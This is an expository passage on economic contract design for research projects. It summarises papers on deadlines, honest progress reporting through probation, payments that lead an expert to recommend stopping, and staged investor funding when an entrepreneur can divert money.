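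In *Don't Kill the Goose that Lays the Golden Eggs*, Katolnik and Schöndube study a manager who enjoys private benefits while a project lasts. More effort makes success more likely but also ends the project, and the benefits, sooner. A strict deadline gives the manager less reason to put off effort, but it also reduces the chance of finishing in time.

### Asking for a progress report

Fixed deadlines work less well when a project needs two breakthroughs and only the researcher knows whether the first has happened. In the example above, a researcher with two weeks left has an 18 percent chance of success if he needs one more breakthrough, but less than 2 percent if he still needs both. If he needs both, he will stop working and divert the money unless the reward is very large.

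The sponsor would like to cancel such a project early, but if she cancels it whenever he admits to having made no progress, he will lie. Green and Taylor show that she can get an honest answer in the following way:

1. She funds the project without any reports up to a *soft deadline*.
2. If he hasn't finished by then, she asks whether he has made the first breakthrough.
3. If he answers yes, she gives him a short, fixed time to complete the project.
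4. If he answers no, she puts the project on probation. She may cancel it at any moment, with the same probability each week, until he reports the breakthrough. He then gets the same fixed time to finish.

She sets the risk of cancellation so that probation without a breakthrough lasts, on average, as long as the fixed time. If that time is eight weeks, a researcher who has made no progress and intends to do nothing can expect to divert eight weeks of funding whether he lies or tells the truth, so he has no reason to lie. A researcher who has made the first breakthrough prefers a guaranteed eight weeks, because he is likely to finish in that time and doesn't want to risk a sudden cancellation.

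Probation also keeps the researcher working. The fixed clock stops during probation, so he still has time for the second breakthrough if the first comes late. If the sponsor instead paid him to leave as soon as he admitted failure, she would get an honest answer but lose the chance that the project would still succeed.

Green and Taylor find that the sponsor benefits from making reports slightly burdensome, for example by requiring paperwork. She does worse if she prevents the researcher from seeing whether he has made progress. Their results depend on the sponsor keeping her promises, including the promise to cancel a project that she and the researcher both know is worth continuing.

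### Paying an expert to say stop

Sometimes nobody knows at the start how long a project should last, and the person best placed to judge is the one whose job depends on it. *Designing Deadlines* (Madsen, 2022) studies a firm advised by an expert who wants to prolong his employment. The best contract again combines a deadline with payments that decline as it approaches. The payments make up for the wages the expert loses by recommending that the project stop, and he has fewer wages left to lose as the deadline gets closer.

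If the firm can also learn something from the project's output, the deadline should be rigid at first and become more flexible as performance declines. In his earlier dissertation, *Optimal project termination with an informed agent* (2016), Madsen calls the payment for stopping a "golden parachute" and finds that the best contract sometimes ends a project too early but never too late. The firm accepts some lost work so that it can pay the expert less for his honesty.

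### An investor who can't refuse

Contracts like these work only if the sponsor can commit to them. *The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2001; revised version published 2005) examines an investor who decides each round whether to fund an entrepreneur. The project may be good or hopeless. Money spent on it without success makes it look less promising, and at some point the investor and entrepreneur should give up.

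The entrepreneur can pocket the money instead of spending it on the project. Success would end the funding, so she has the same reason as the worker to keep the project unfinished. Pocketing the money also reveals nothing about the project, so it looks as promising as before and she can ask for another round.

Suppose a round costs $10,000 and gives a good project a 10 percent chance of earning $1 million. If the project has a probability α of being good, the round earns $100,000 × α on average, so it is worth funding if α is above 10 percent. But the investor has to get back $10,000 on average, and the entrepreneur has to expect at least another $10,000 from success or she will pocket the money. Even in a final round, α therefore has to be above 20 percent. If she expects further rounds, success also means losing those, so she needs a larger share.

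Seeing how the entrepreneur uses the money doesn't necessarily protect an investor better. When he sees that she has pocketed it, he also knows that the project is still worth funding, so he can't credibly refuse. He can make prolonging the project less attractive only by releasing money more slowly. As the project becomes less promising, funding becomes very slow, and it stops while the project is still worth pursuing.

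An investor who can't see how the entrepreneur uses his money assumes that she has spent it on the project. Each round without success makes him more pessimistic, whatever she actually did, so he will stop funding her by a definite date. Because she knows this, she gains less from prolonging the project. She still benefits from knowing more than he does, and funding still stops too early. But Bergemann and Hege find that the benefit of a definite end always outweighs the drawback of her knowing more, so the project is worth more when the investor doesn't watch.
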